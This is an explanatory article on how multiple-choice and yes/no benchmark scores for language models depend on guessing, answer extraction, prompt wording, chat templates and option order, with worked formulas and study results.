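# Why accuracy on multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks can mislead, and what to report instead

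## What a multiple-choice or yes/no score measures

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks use a forced-choice format, in which the model must pick one of the answers supplied, such as four lettered options or yes and no. For each question, the benchmark's makers mark one answer as correct, called the key. Developers usually publish a single percentage per benchmark, the headline accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model's pick matched the key.

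The multiple-choice format comes from testing people. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace it to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. By their count, 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used suite for evaluating language models, were multiple-choice, as were 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. These figures are for suites from 2023 and 2024, but researchers still test the newest models on multiple-choice sets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

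### From question to percentage

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams. One high school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The correct answer, called the key, is B. The other three are distractors, wrong options meant to look plausible. Anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends will get 75.

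To put such a question to GPT-3, the researchers wrote a prompt with a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, the question and its options, and finally the word "Answer:". A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but the researchers compared only the probabilities of A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the model's choice. Suppose the correct answer is B and the probabilities were 0.30 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.10 for D. The model's choice is B, so the question earns one point. If B had been 0.29 and A 0.30, the question would have earned nothing, and the final percentage would not show how close the two probabilities were. The procedure that turns a model's output into a chosen option is called the readout. Evaluators use several readouts, which can give different letters for the same question.

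Accuracy is then an average. Write c_i = 1 if the choice on question i matches the key and c_i = 0 if it does not. Over N questions,

A = (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_N) / N.

MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, while the three smaller ones scored within about a point of 25%.

A yes/no question is scored the same way, but with only two options. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia passages containing the answers. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. According to the passage, the team reached the finals once, in 2016, and lost, so the correct answer is no. The model reads the passage and the question, the evaluator reduces its output to yes or no, and the model gets one point if that answer is correct and zero otherwise.

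BoolQ also shows two ways a score can depend on the answer key as well as the model. First, about 62% of its answers are yes, so a program that always answered yes would score about 62%. Models can show a milder form of this behaviour, called response bias, in which they lean toward one answer. Second, the key contains errors. When three of the researchers carefully relabelled 110 items, the original annotations agreed with theirs 90% of the time. Of the 11 disagreements, six were debatable and five were plain mistakes. On that estimate, a model that read every passage as those three did would score only about 90%.

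Evaluators accept such defects because grading takes almost no effort. A program compares two letters, and anyone who repeats the comparison on the same outputs gets the same result. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free-text answers are "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and have no standard metric. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) add in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* that human graders also find open answers difficult and subjective to mark. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the formats on Chinese questions about maternity and infant care. They needed people to judge every long answer and did so for a sample of 100 questions. A program can grade MMLU's 14,079 multiple-choice questions without a human grader.

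### Chance and the guessing model

A model that picks options at random has an expected accuracy called the chance baseline, which *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) defines as 1 divided by the number of choices. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives it as 25% for MMLU and for OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and as 20% for CommonsenseQA, which has five options. For yes/no questions it is 50%. On a short test, luck can also move a score well away from this baseline. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions, so a random guesser can expect about 50 right answers, but roughly one in three such guessers will score more than six questions above or below that.

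The chance baseline leads to a simple model of what a score contains. Let p be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. It gets all of those right. On the remaining share, 1 − p, it guesses, and one guess in k succeeds:

A = p + (1 − p)/k, and therefore p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The same accuracy can reflect different amounts of knowledge, depending on the number of options. Suppose a model scores 70% and guesses at random on every question it can't answer. With four options, it answers (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 60% of the questions without guessing, so out of 100 questions it gets those 60 right and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly. With two options, it answers only (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 40% without guessing, and guesses 30 of the other 60 correctly.

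| Accuracy | p with 2 options | p with 4 options | p with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 89% |

Examiners used this reasoning long before language models existed. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives the classroom version, R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. For 70 right and 30 wrong answers on four-option questions, the result is 70 − 30/3 = 60, which matches the 60% above. If every question has the same number of options and no model skips any, the correction only rescales the scores and cannot change the order of the models. It becomes useful when the number of options varies. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, applies it to each question, giving 1 for a right answer and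 −1/(K − 1) for a wrong one, where K is the number of options for that question. A wrong answer therefore loses a full point on a two-option question and a third of a point on a four-option question.

The formula assumes that a model guesses uniformly among the options when it does not know the answer. Frary calls that view of guessing simplistic and considers the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer. On questions it cannot answer, a model with partial knowledge does better than uniform guessing, while a misinformed model does worse. Suppose one model knows no answer outright but can always rule out two of the four options, and another knows half the answers and holds a firm false belief about each of the rest. Both have an expected score of 50%, so the formula gives p = 33% for both, although the true shares of answers known are 0% and 50%. Language models may also depart from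 uniform guessing by favouring a particular letter or position when unsure.

### From a score to a claim about knowledge

People usually take a headline accuracy as evidence that the model knows medicine, say, or can do algebra, not just that it picks the right letters. In *Revisiting the Self-Consistency Challenges in Multi-Choice Question Formats*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe how evaluators usually conclude that a model has the knowledge a question requires if it chooses the correct option.

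That inference also assumes that knowledge survives changes that leave the correct answer the same. A student who knows that there are 76 whole numbers from 25 to 100 will pick 76 whether it is option B or option D. The setting is everything an evaluator can change about how a question is asked and scored without changing the correct answer: the order of the options, their labels, the wording, the format and the scoring method. If a model's answers change with the setting, a percentage measured in one setting reflects both the model and that setting.

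In *Beyond the Answers*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply a strict form of the premise, counting a model as proficient at a question only if it gives the same correct answer in every order of the options. They put 452 MMLU questions to several models in four orders each. Baichuan2-13B, an open model from 2023, scored 70.21% in the original order but got only 39.38% of the questions right in all four. Under the guessing model, the original score implies a p of 60%. A uniform guesser gets a question right in all four orders only once in 256 attempts, so the guessing model also predicts that about 60% of the questions should come out right in all four. The actual figure was about 20 points lower, so on a substantial part of the test Baichuan2-13B was neither reliably right nor guessing at random.

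The strict form is hard to meet, however. A model that got each question right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would be right in every order on 81% of questions if tested in four orders, and on 66% if tested in eight. Adding settings can only lower the share of questions right in every setting or leave it unchanged, so a low share does not by itself prove ignorance. The evidence better supports a weaker premise, that stable answers are more likely to be right. In the same experiment, GPT-3.5 was correct on 85% of the MMLU questions where its answer held in all four orders, 41% where it held in three, and 8% where it held in only two.

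Reordering the options leaves the task unchanged, but removing them requires the model to produce an answer it could previously recognise. Frary noted that human examinees also recognise answers they cannot produce. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on medical questions with and without the options, and attributes a substantial part of the multiple-choice score to skill in using the options. A failure after reordering is therefore stronger evidence against a claim of knowledge than a failure after removal.

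Researchers can measure how much of a score depends on the setting. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to about twenty models in several equivalent wordings, including the benchmark's own. Ordinary accuracy must then lie between the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one. On MMLU the median distance between these two limits was 37% of the questions, far larger than the few points that often separate neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The figure may not carry over to the strongest current systems, because the models answered without extended reasoning. People checked whether the rewordings kept their meaning on three other benchmarks, but not on MMLU.

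### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers match the key. A model is consistent on a question if it gives an answer with the same content across settings, whether or not that answer is correct. Accuracy and consistency can improve separately. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini changed its choice with the order of the options on a substantially smaller share of MMLU questions when it used a two-stage method instead of answering directly, but its accuracy showed no clear change.

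Instability is easiest to notice when the total score changes. Li and colleagues took 291 grade-school science questions from the ARC benchmark, kept the correct answer at D, and swapped the first two options. GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by 14.8 points from 51.2%, and GPT-4's changed by 3.1 points from 93.5%. Both models are now old, but the example shows how much an arbitrary choice of order could once affect a published score.

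Steady accuracy when options are reordered does not show that the answers stayed the same, because gains and losses can cancel. A program that always picks the first of four options scores 25% in every order if the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, yet its choice changes whenever a different option comes first. Real models show a milder version of this effect. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1-sol 1,700 questions in the original order and again with the options reversed. It lost 56 correct answers, gained 62, and switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions. The net gain of six correct answers raised accuracy by about a third of a percentage point, while 170 answers (one in ten) changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which a comparison of two single runs cannot separate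 from the effect of order.

A model can also answer consistently and still be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions, three of them multiple-choice. They varied each question in up to ten ways, including by reordering, relabelling and paraphrasing. They scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1, treated 0.8 or more as high consistency, and sorted 23,170 observations as follows.

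| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High consistency | 19,579 (84.5%) | 1,213 (5.2%) |
| Low consistency | 1,577 (6.8%) | 801 (3.5%) |

Highly consistent answers were wrong less often than the others, about 6% of the time compared with 34%. But they were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all errors, and in more than three-quarters of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. An evaluator who checked only for consistency would have accepted all 1,213 of these errors as reliable. These proportions come only from finance questions and may differ in other fields.

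## How prompt wording and answer extraction change the score

Changing how answers are extracted can change a score even when the model's responses stay the same. Changing the prompt's wording can also change the score, either because the model chooses a different option or because it states the same choice in a form that the extraction method misses. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that the model chose different answers.

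### The main readouts

The method that Hendrycks and colleagues used for GPT-3, which takes the most probable letter after "Answer:", is the first-token readout:

choice = the label ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(ℓ | prompt).

Picking the answer label with the highest next-token probability takes one step of computation per question, but it ignores every token that is not a label. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", as the start of a sentence, and 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to A, B, C and D. This method returns A, although the model would almost certainly have written a sentence, which might have ended in B.

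Evaluators can also compare the full text of the options. They append each option to the prompt in turn and record the probability of every token in it, given the tokens before. The product of these is the probability of the whole option. Each extra token multiplies in another number below 1, however, so long options tend to lose. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. For an option with the tokens t_1, ..., t_n,

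score = (1/n) × [log P(t_1 | prompt) + log P(t_2 | prompt, t_1) + ... + log P(t_n | prompt, t_1, ..., t_(n−1))].

Length normalisation, which scores each option by its average log-probability per token instead of its total probability, can change which answer is selected. If one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10 and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the short option has the higher total probability (0.10 against 0.0625), but the long one has the higher average log-probability (−0.69 against −2.30). Shepard (2026) used length normalisation to score multiple-choice answers in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*.

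Neither method works when the model explains itself before choosing. The evaluator instead searches the finished response for the answer. Pattern matching does this with regular expressions, which are search templates such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 such patterns, tried them in order and kept the first match. If no pattern matches, the program records no answer and the model gets no point.

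The evaluator can instead give the question, the options and the response to a second language model, which interprets the response and returns a letter. A related method uses the second model as a judge, which also receives the correct answer and decides only whether the response matches it.

These methods can give very different results for the same response. Suppose a model answers the MMLU question about the list 25, 26, ..., 100, where the key is B (76), by writing, "A quick subtraction gives 75, but that misses one end of the list. There are 76 numbers."

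| Readout | Answer recorded | Points |
|---|---|---|
| First token | A (75) | 0 |
| Pattern matching | none | 0 |
| Second model | B (76) | 1 |

The first-token readout counts the article "A" as the label A. Pattern matching fails because the response never names a letter. A competent second model would match the answer, 76, to option B.

Readout errors can run in both directions. Let A be the share of questions that the model really answers correctly, m the share that it answers correctly but the readout marks wrong, and w the share that it answers wrongly, or not at all, but the readout marks right. Then

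recorded accuracy = A − m + w.

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly under each of two prompts, but answer extraction misses the correct answer on 1% of all questions under one prompt and 15% under the other. The recorded scores are then 69% and 55%. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would conclude that the model is sensitive to wording.

### First tokens and written answers

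The first-token readout suited early models such as GPT-3, which continued a text but followed instructions poorly. Developers then trained models to hold conversations, and those models often open with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable first letter with the option the model chose in its written answer. In the worst settings, the two differed on more than 60% of questions. Prompts that forced the model to begin with a letter did not make them match.

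*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study on MMLU, told four open models to reply with a single letter. To extract the written answers, the study trained a separate model on human-labelled responses, and its output matched the labels about 99% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text | Questions on which the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
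| Llama-2-7B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama models began with a space, so the answer came after the first token. Reading a later token helped a little, but reading the text still gave more stable results. The researchers also added typing errors to the questions and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is 0 when the answer never changes. For Gemma, the entropy was 0.60 by first token and 0.40 by text. For Mistral, whose first tokens and text mostly agreed, it was 0.32 and 0.34. Reading the text was therefore more robust when the two methods disagreed, and made little difference otherwise.

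With the first-token readout, a model can also get points for answers it never gave. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. Comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters still produces a top letter for each question, and some of these match the answer key by chance.

The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024. The results show that a first-token score can misrepresent the answers a chat model would give a user, but the size of the gap depends on how closely the model follows the requested format. Mistral-7B already followed it closely enough that the two accuracies differed by less than half a point.

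### Checking extraction against people

Scoring a model's written response requires a reliable way to find the answer in it. Molfese and colleagues tested this on eight open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini. They used OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked and corrected. Each model answered under four prompts. One didn't specify a format, one asked for reasoning first, one required the form "Answer: [label]", and one gave five solved examples.

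Four doctoral students then read 1,000 responses to MMLU-Redux, 250 for each prompt, and recorded which option the model meant or that it gave no valid answer. The table below shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, multiplied by 100. The last row shows the students' agreement with each other.

| Readout | Free format | Reasoning first | Fixed format | Solved examples |
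|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Between people | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The two xFinder models are language models that other researchers trained to extract answers. With a fixed format, both models and the pattern matcher came close to human agreement. With a free format, the readouts agreed less with each other, and the choice of readout changed the scores. On the same OpenBookQA questions with the same instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% by pattern matching, 85.2% by xFinder and 87% by first token, a range of 10 points.

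Requiring a fixed answer format, such as a bare letter, makes extraction easier but can lower the model's real accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, with xFinder extracting the answers, the eight models scored on average 1.7 points higher with a free format than with a fixed one, and 2.5 points higher on the science and mathematics questions.

Extraction models also make mistakes. One response stated that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The students' rules counted such a contradiction as no valid answer, whereas xFinder tended to extract one of the letters. To measure this, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning contradicted the final answer and 1,000 in which it supported several answers. The larger xFinder model flagged only 1.9% of the contradictions and 10.9% of the multiple answers.

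A model used to extract answers can solve the question itself, adding its own knowledge to the score of the model under test, especially when the responses are vague. In one test, xFinder-Llama received texts that listed the options and mentioned that one was correct, without choosing any. On MMLU-Redux, it still returned a letter for 58.9% of these texts under one phrasing, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, compared with about 25% expected from random picks.

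### Wording and format

A widely cited study from the Llama-2 generation of models, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, in prompts that contained solved examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. A format that suited one model was also a poor guide to what suited another, so testing models with the same format does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat and that the instability persists at larger scales, but the evidence it cites for the effect of scale dates from 2024.

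Scores can still vary widely with the prompt on somewhat newer models. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between the solved examples in the prompt, trying 30 characters such as a line break, a comma and a question mark.

| Model | Lowest MMLU accuracy | Highest | Mean over 30 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 39.8% |
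| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 69.3% |

An evaluator could put any of the three smaller models in first place by choosing the character. Much of GPT-4o's 46-point range, the widest, comes from one outlier. Its score with a question mark is about four standard deviations below its mean, while its best score is only about one above. The range depends only on these two extremes, so it doesn't show how the model did with the other 28 characters.

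Su and colleagues report only MMLU accuracy, so a lower score could mean that the model chose worse answers or that the scoring missed correct ones. The absolute scores suggest that the setup itself lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B reached at most 52% in their tests, but about 69% with solved examples in the experiment by Molfese and colleagues, who presented the examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of putting everything into one message. Molfese and colleagues also used MMLU-Redux, a cleaner set of questions, which may account for some of the gap. Adding one line to the prompt to name the separator raised Qwen2.5-7B's mean accuracy from 49.7% to 63.9%, so much of the loss did not come from missing knowledge.

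Some evidence suggests that the character separating the examples also affects the model's internal processing. In a separate task, Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a key in a list. The right key received a 25% higher attention score when a line break separated the examples than when a space did. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens.) Accuracy on that task ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the character.

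Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried to separate the effects of prompt wording and answer extraction. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in instructions, labels and requested answer format. For the four open models, they scored the multiple-choice sets both by the probabilities of the options and by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the written answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% (chance) to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt in this case came from the scoring method.

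The standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B, also fell, from 14 points to under 2, when a judge read its answers. Some of the instability reported for the Llama-2 generation may therefore have been evaluator error, although this experiment did not repeat the formats that produced the 76-point spread.

Three students graded Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each multiple-choice set under all 12 templates, and the judge almost always agreed with them. Although average accuracy was steady across templates, whether Gemma-2 got a question right depended on the template for 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 20% of the OpenBookQA questions and 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. These shares are rough because each set had only 50 questions. The changes come from the model rather than from random sampling, since the models always took their most probable next token. Rankings of the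 four open models on GPQA Diamond also stayed fairly unstable. The average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means an identical ranking, rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this more strongly for average accuracy on easier questions, where a model answers correctly under almost any wording, than for individual answers to hard questions.

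The score still depends on the evaluator's choices when a model judges the answers. The standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge score was 2 points when it judged its own answers and half a point when GPT-4o-mini judged them. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure a judge's sensitivity to wording before they rely on it.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examines how five kinds of instruction about answer format affect accuracy, using 140,000 responses from four models on seven tasks. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy was associated with the share of responses that a program could parse. An unparseable answer is a real failure for a developer who needs machine-readable output, but a measurement error for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the task.

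These results do not establish how much the strongest current systems depend on wording. The newest models that Hua and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025. When the judge graded their answers on ARC-Challenge, their scores varied little across wordings, but the scores were about 95% or higher, which left little room for variation.

### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, that marks who is speaking and where each message begins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every training stage after the first relies on this template. An evaluation program has to reproduce the template, and an error is easy to overlook because the model still answers.

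Shepard found such an error in a downloaded copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which came with a wrong and much shorter template. Over 3,991 questions about supplied texts, the wrong template lowered the score by 4.76 points in multiple choice and 5.81 points in free-form answers. On questions that required the model to combine two facts, the drop was between 8 and 10 points. The multiple-choice scores came from the probabilities of the options, so the drop there can't be due to a program misreading a written answer. The model did choose worse answers, but the evaluator's software caused this. Shepard measured only one model but notes that other copies carry the same template.

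Using the correct template can lower a model's score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the models' own templates lowered accuracy for all six models in the test setup, usually by a substantial amount, so the researchers left the templates out. Two evaluators can therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, and readers can compare those scores only if both evaluators state whether they used the template.

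Templates can also interfere with reasoning. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) criticises how lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program, presents MMLU-Pro to chat models. The program places the cue "Let's think step by step" where it prevents Qwen 3 from reasoning between the special markers it was trained to use.

### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers makes the first-token readout irrelevant, but Molfese and colleagues show that it also makes the answer harder to extract. The next table compares accuracy on MMLU-Redux with a fixed format and with reasoning first.

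| Model | Pattern matching: fixed format | Pattern matching: reasoning first | xFinder: fixed format | xFinder: reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.4% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning appears to lower the first three models' scores by 4 to 6 points when pattern matching extracts the answers, but hardly at all when xFinder does. Most of the apparent drop therefore comes from pattern matching failing to find the answers. The two strongest models in the table gain 3 to 5 points from reasoning with either extraction method.

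Some of the remaining losses are not extraction errors. Even human readers found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 responses with reasoning, compared with 5 of the 250 in the fixed format. In 11 of the 29, the model contradicted itself or gave several answers, which is the model's own failure. Another 10 hit the researchers' 512-token limit. Evaluators now test models that reason at much greater length, and a limit that is too low would cause unfinished responses to be scored as wrong.

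Molfese and colleagues used one wording for each of their four prompts, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes answers change less when a prompt is reworded.

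## How the order and labels of the options pull answers

The order of the options can change a model's choice even when the prompt wording and the answer extraction stay fixed. The model may favour a certain letter or place in the list, or it may give two options such similar probabilities that reordering them changes its answer. Evaluators can measure the combined effect of these causes with a rotation test, which puts every option under every letter.

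### The rotation test

In a rotation test, the evaluator asks each question once per rotation of its options. With four options, the order ABCD becomes DABC, then CDAB, then BCDA, so each option appears once under each letter. The evaluator compares the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, so a model that picks A every time has given four different answers.

In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) ran this test on 41 released versions of open models, using 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. One question was which type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small open model, answered as follows:

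| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat (correct) |
| 2 | electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
| 3 | solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| 4 | light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

An evaluator who used only the original order would have recorded a correct answer. The content of the options still had some influence. In the last three rotations, "heat" received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability the model gave the four letters, but A received 56%, 56% and 68%.

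A question flips if the content of the option the model chooses changes in at least one rotation. The flip rate, FL, is the share of questions that flip, and computing it does not require the answer key. Ok and colleagues used the first-token readout and assume that it always gives the same answer for the same option order, which would mean that any flip comes from the reordering.

Four rotations cover only four of the 24 possible orders of four options. When Ok and colleagues ran some of the models under all 24, the average flip rate rose from 37.7% to 47.2%. The ranking of the results hardly changed, so rotations work well for comparing models, but they miss some of the questions whose answer depends on the order.

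### Letters, positions and close options

Phi-3-mini may have favoured the letter A or whichever option came first. A rotation test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the first option is always labelled A.

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of the options' order from that of their labels. They computed a model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer is A, then on those whose correct answer is B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. A standard deviation of 0 means the model does equally well wherever the correct answer is. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the first option might carry the letter B and the second D, it was still 5.1. When they removed the labels and had the model write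 out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that the uneven accuracy came mainly from a preference for certain letters.

That conclusion fits GPT-3.5 better than some of the other models. Without labels, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of Llama-2-70B on MMLU grew slightly. For the open models, the experiment changed two things at once, because removing the labels also meant comparing the probabilities of whole options instead of letters.

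Another check is to change the labels. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that if the cause is a preference for particular letters, the preference should move when the labels change. Zheng and colleagues replaced A to D with lower-case letters and with numbers, and the value for GPT-3.5 on MMLU became 6.8 with the lower-case letters and 3.8 with the numbers. The imbalance persisted under both, so the model may favour some symbols in every set, or it may also favour certain positions.

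A mild preference for A changes the answer only when the model is unsure. If the preference multiplies the odds of whichever option is labeled A by 1.5, it can overturn another option's narrow lead of 40% to 35%, but not a lead of 90% to 5%. Ok and colleagues tested this by measuring the gap between a model's two most probable letters in the original order. They compared questions where the model's answer changed when the options were rotated with questions where it stayed the same. In pairs from the same model and benchmark, the question with the changed answer had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The relation also held, less strongly, among questions the model got wrong in every rotation, so it is not explained only by models changing their answers on questions they get wrong.

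Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, found the same pattern in two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. On questions with the smallest gap between the two leading options, changing the order of the options changed the answer about 70% of the time, compared with at most 2% on questions with the largest gap. Part of this relation comes from the method, because the gap and the changes in answer are calculated from the same probabilities.

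Compressing a model can change which letter it favours. People who run models on their own computers often store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. At full precision, Qwen3-0.6B put 40% of its answers on D. After Khan and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits, it put 78% on A, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. Rounding to 6 bits did not reduce accuracy. Because compression can shift the letter preference, a correction made for the original model may not suit the compressed copy.

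### Flip rate and positional skew

Researchers often summarise the effect of option order with a single number for how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Let f(r) be the share of all answers, over all questions and rotations, that fall on letter r. With K options, an even split would put 1/K on each letter, and the pooled spread is the standard deviation around that value:

spread(f) = √{ [ (f(1) − 1/K)² + ... + (f(K) − 1/K)² ] / K }.

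Ok and colleagues show that this number is the product of two others. A question whose answer never changes puts exactly one answer on each letter, because its chosen option visits every letter once. Only flipping questions can make the split uneven. Let g(r) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. The overall share is then a weighted average of an even split and g:

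f(r) = (1 − FL) × 1/K + FL × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = FL × [g(r) − 1/K].

Every letter's deviation from an even split is FL times its deviation among the flipping questions, so the standard deviations have the same ratio:

spread(f) = FL × spread(g).

Ok and colleagues call spread(g) the positional skew. The flip rate measures how often reordering the options changes an answer, and the positional skew measures how unevenly those changing answers are distributed across the letters. The identity holds exactly for any model, as long as every option appears equally often under every letter.

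Two very different models can have the same pooled spread, as this constructed example shows.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 5% |
| Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Positional skew | 0.0866 | 0.3464 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% | 28%, 24%, 24%, 24% |
| Pooled spread | 0.0173 | 0.0173 |

For Model X, the deviations from 25% are 0.15 for A and −0.05 for each of the other letters. The skew is √[(0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4] = 0.0866, and multiplying it by the flip rate of 0.20 gives 0.0173. The order affects four times as many questions for Model X as for Model Y, but Model Y nearly always picks A when it flips. An evaluator who saw only the letter shares could not tell the two apart.

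Accuracy limits how high the flip rate can go. A flipping question must be wrong in at least one rotation, because the model cannot pick the correct option every time and also change its answer. If A is the accuracy averaged over all rotations, N questions produce N × K × (1 − A) wrong answers, and there cannot be more flipping questions than wrong answers. Therefore

FL ≤ K(1 − A).

With four options and 95% accuracy, at most 20% of the questions can flip. At 75% accuracy or below, there is no such limit. A low flip rate on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust. In *Maya a1* (2026), for example, gemma4-31b flipped on 0.9% of 106 three-option questions about sentiment. Its average accuracy was 99.4%, so at most about 1.8% could have flipped.

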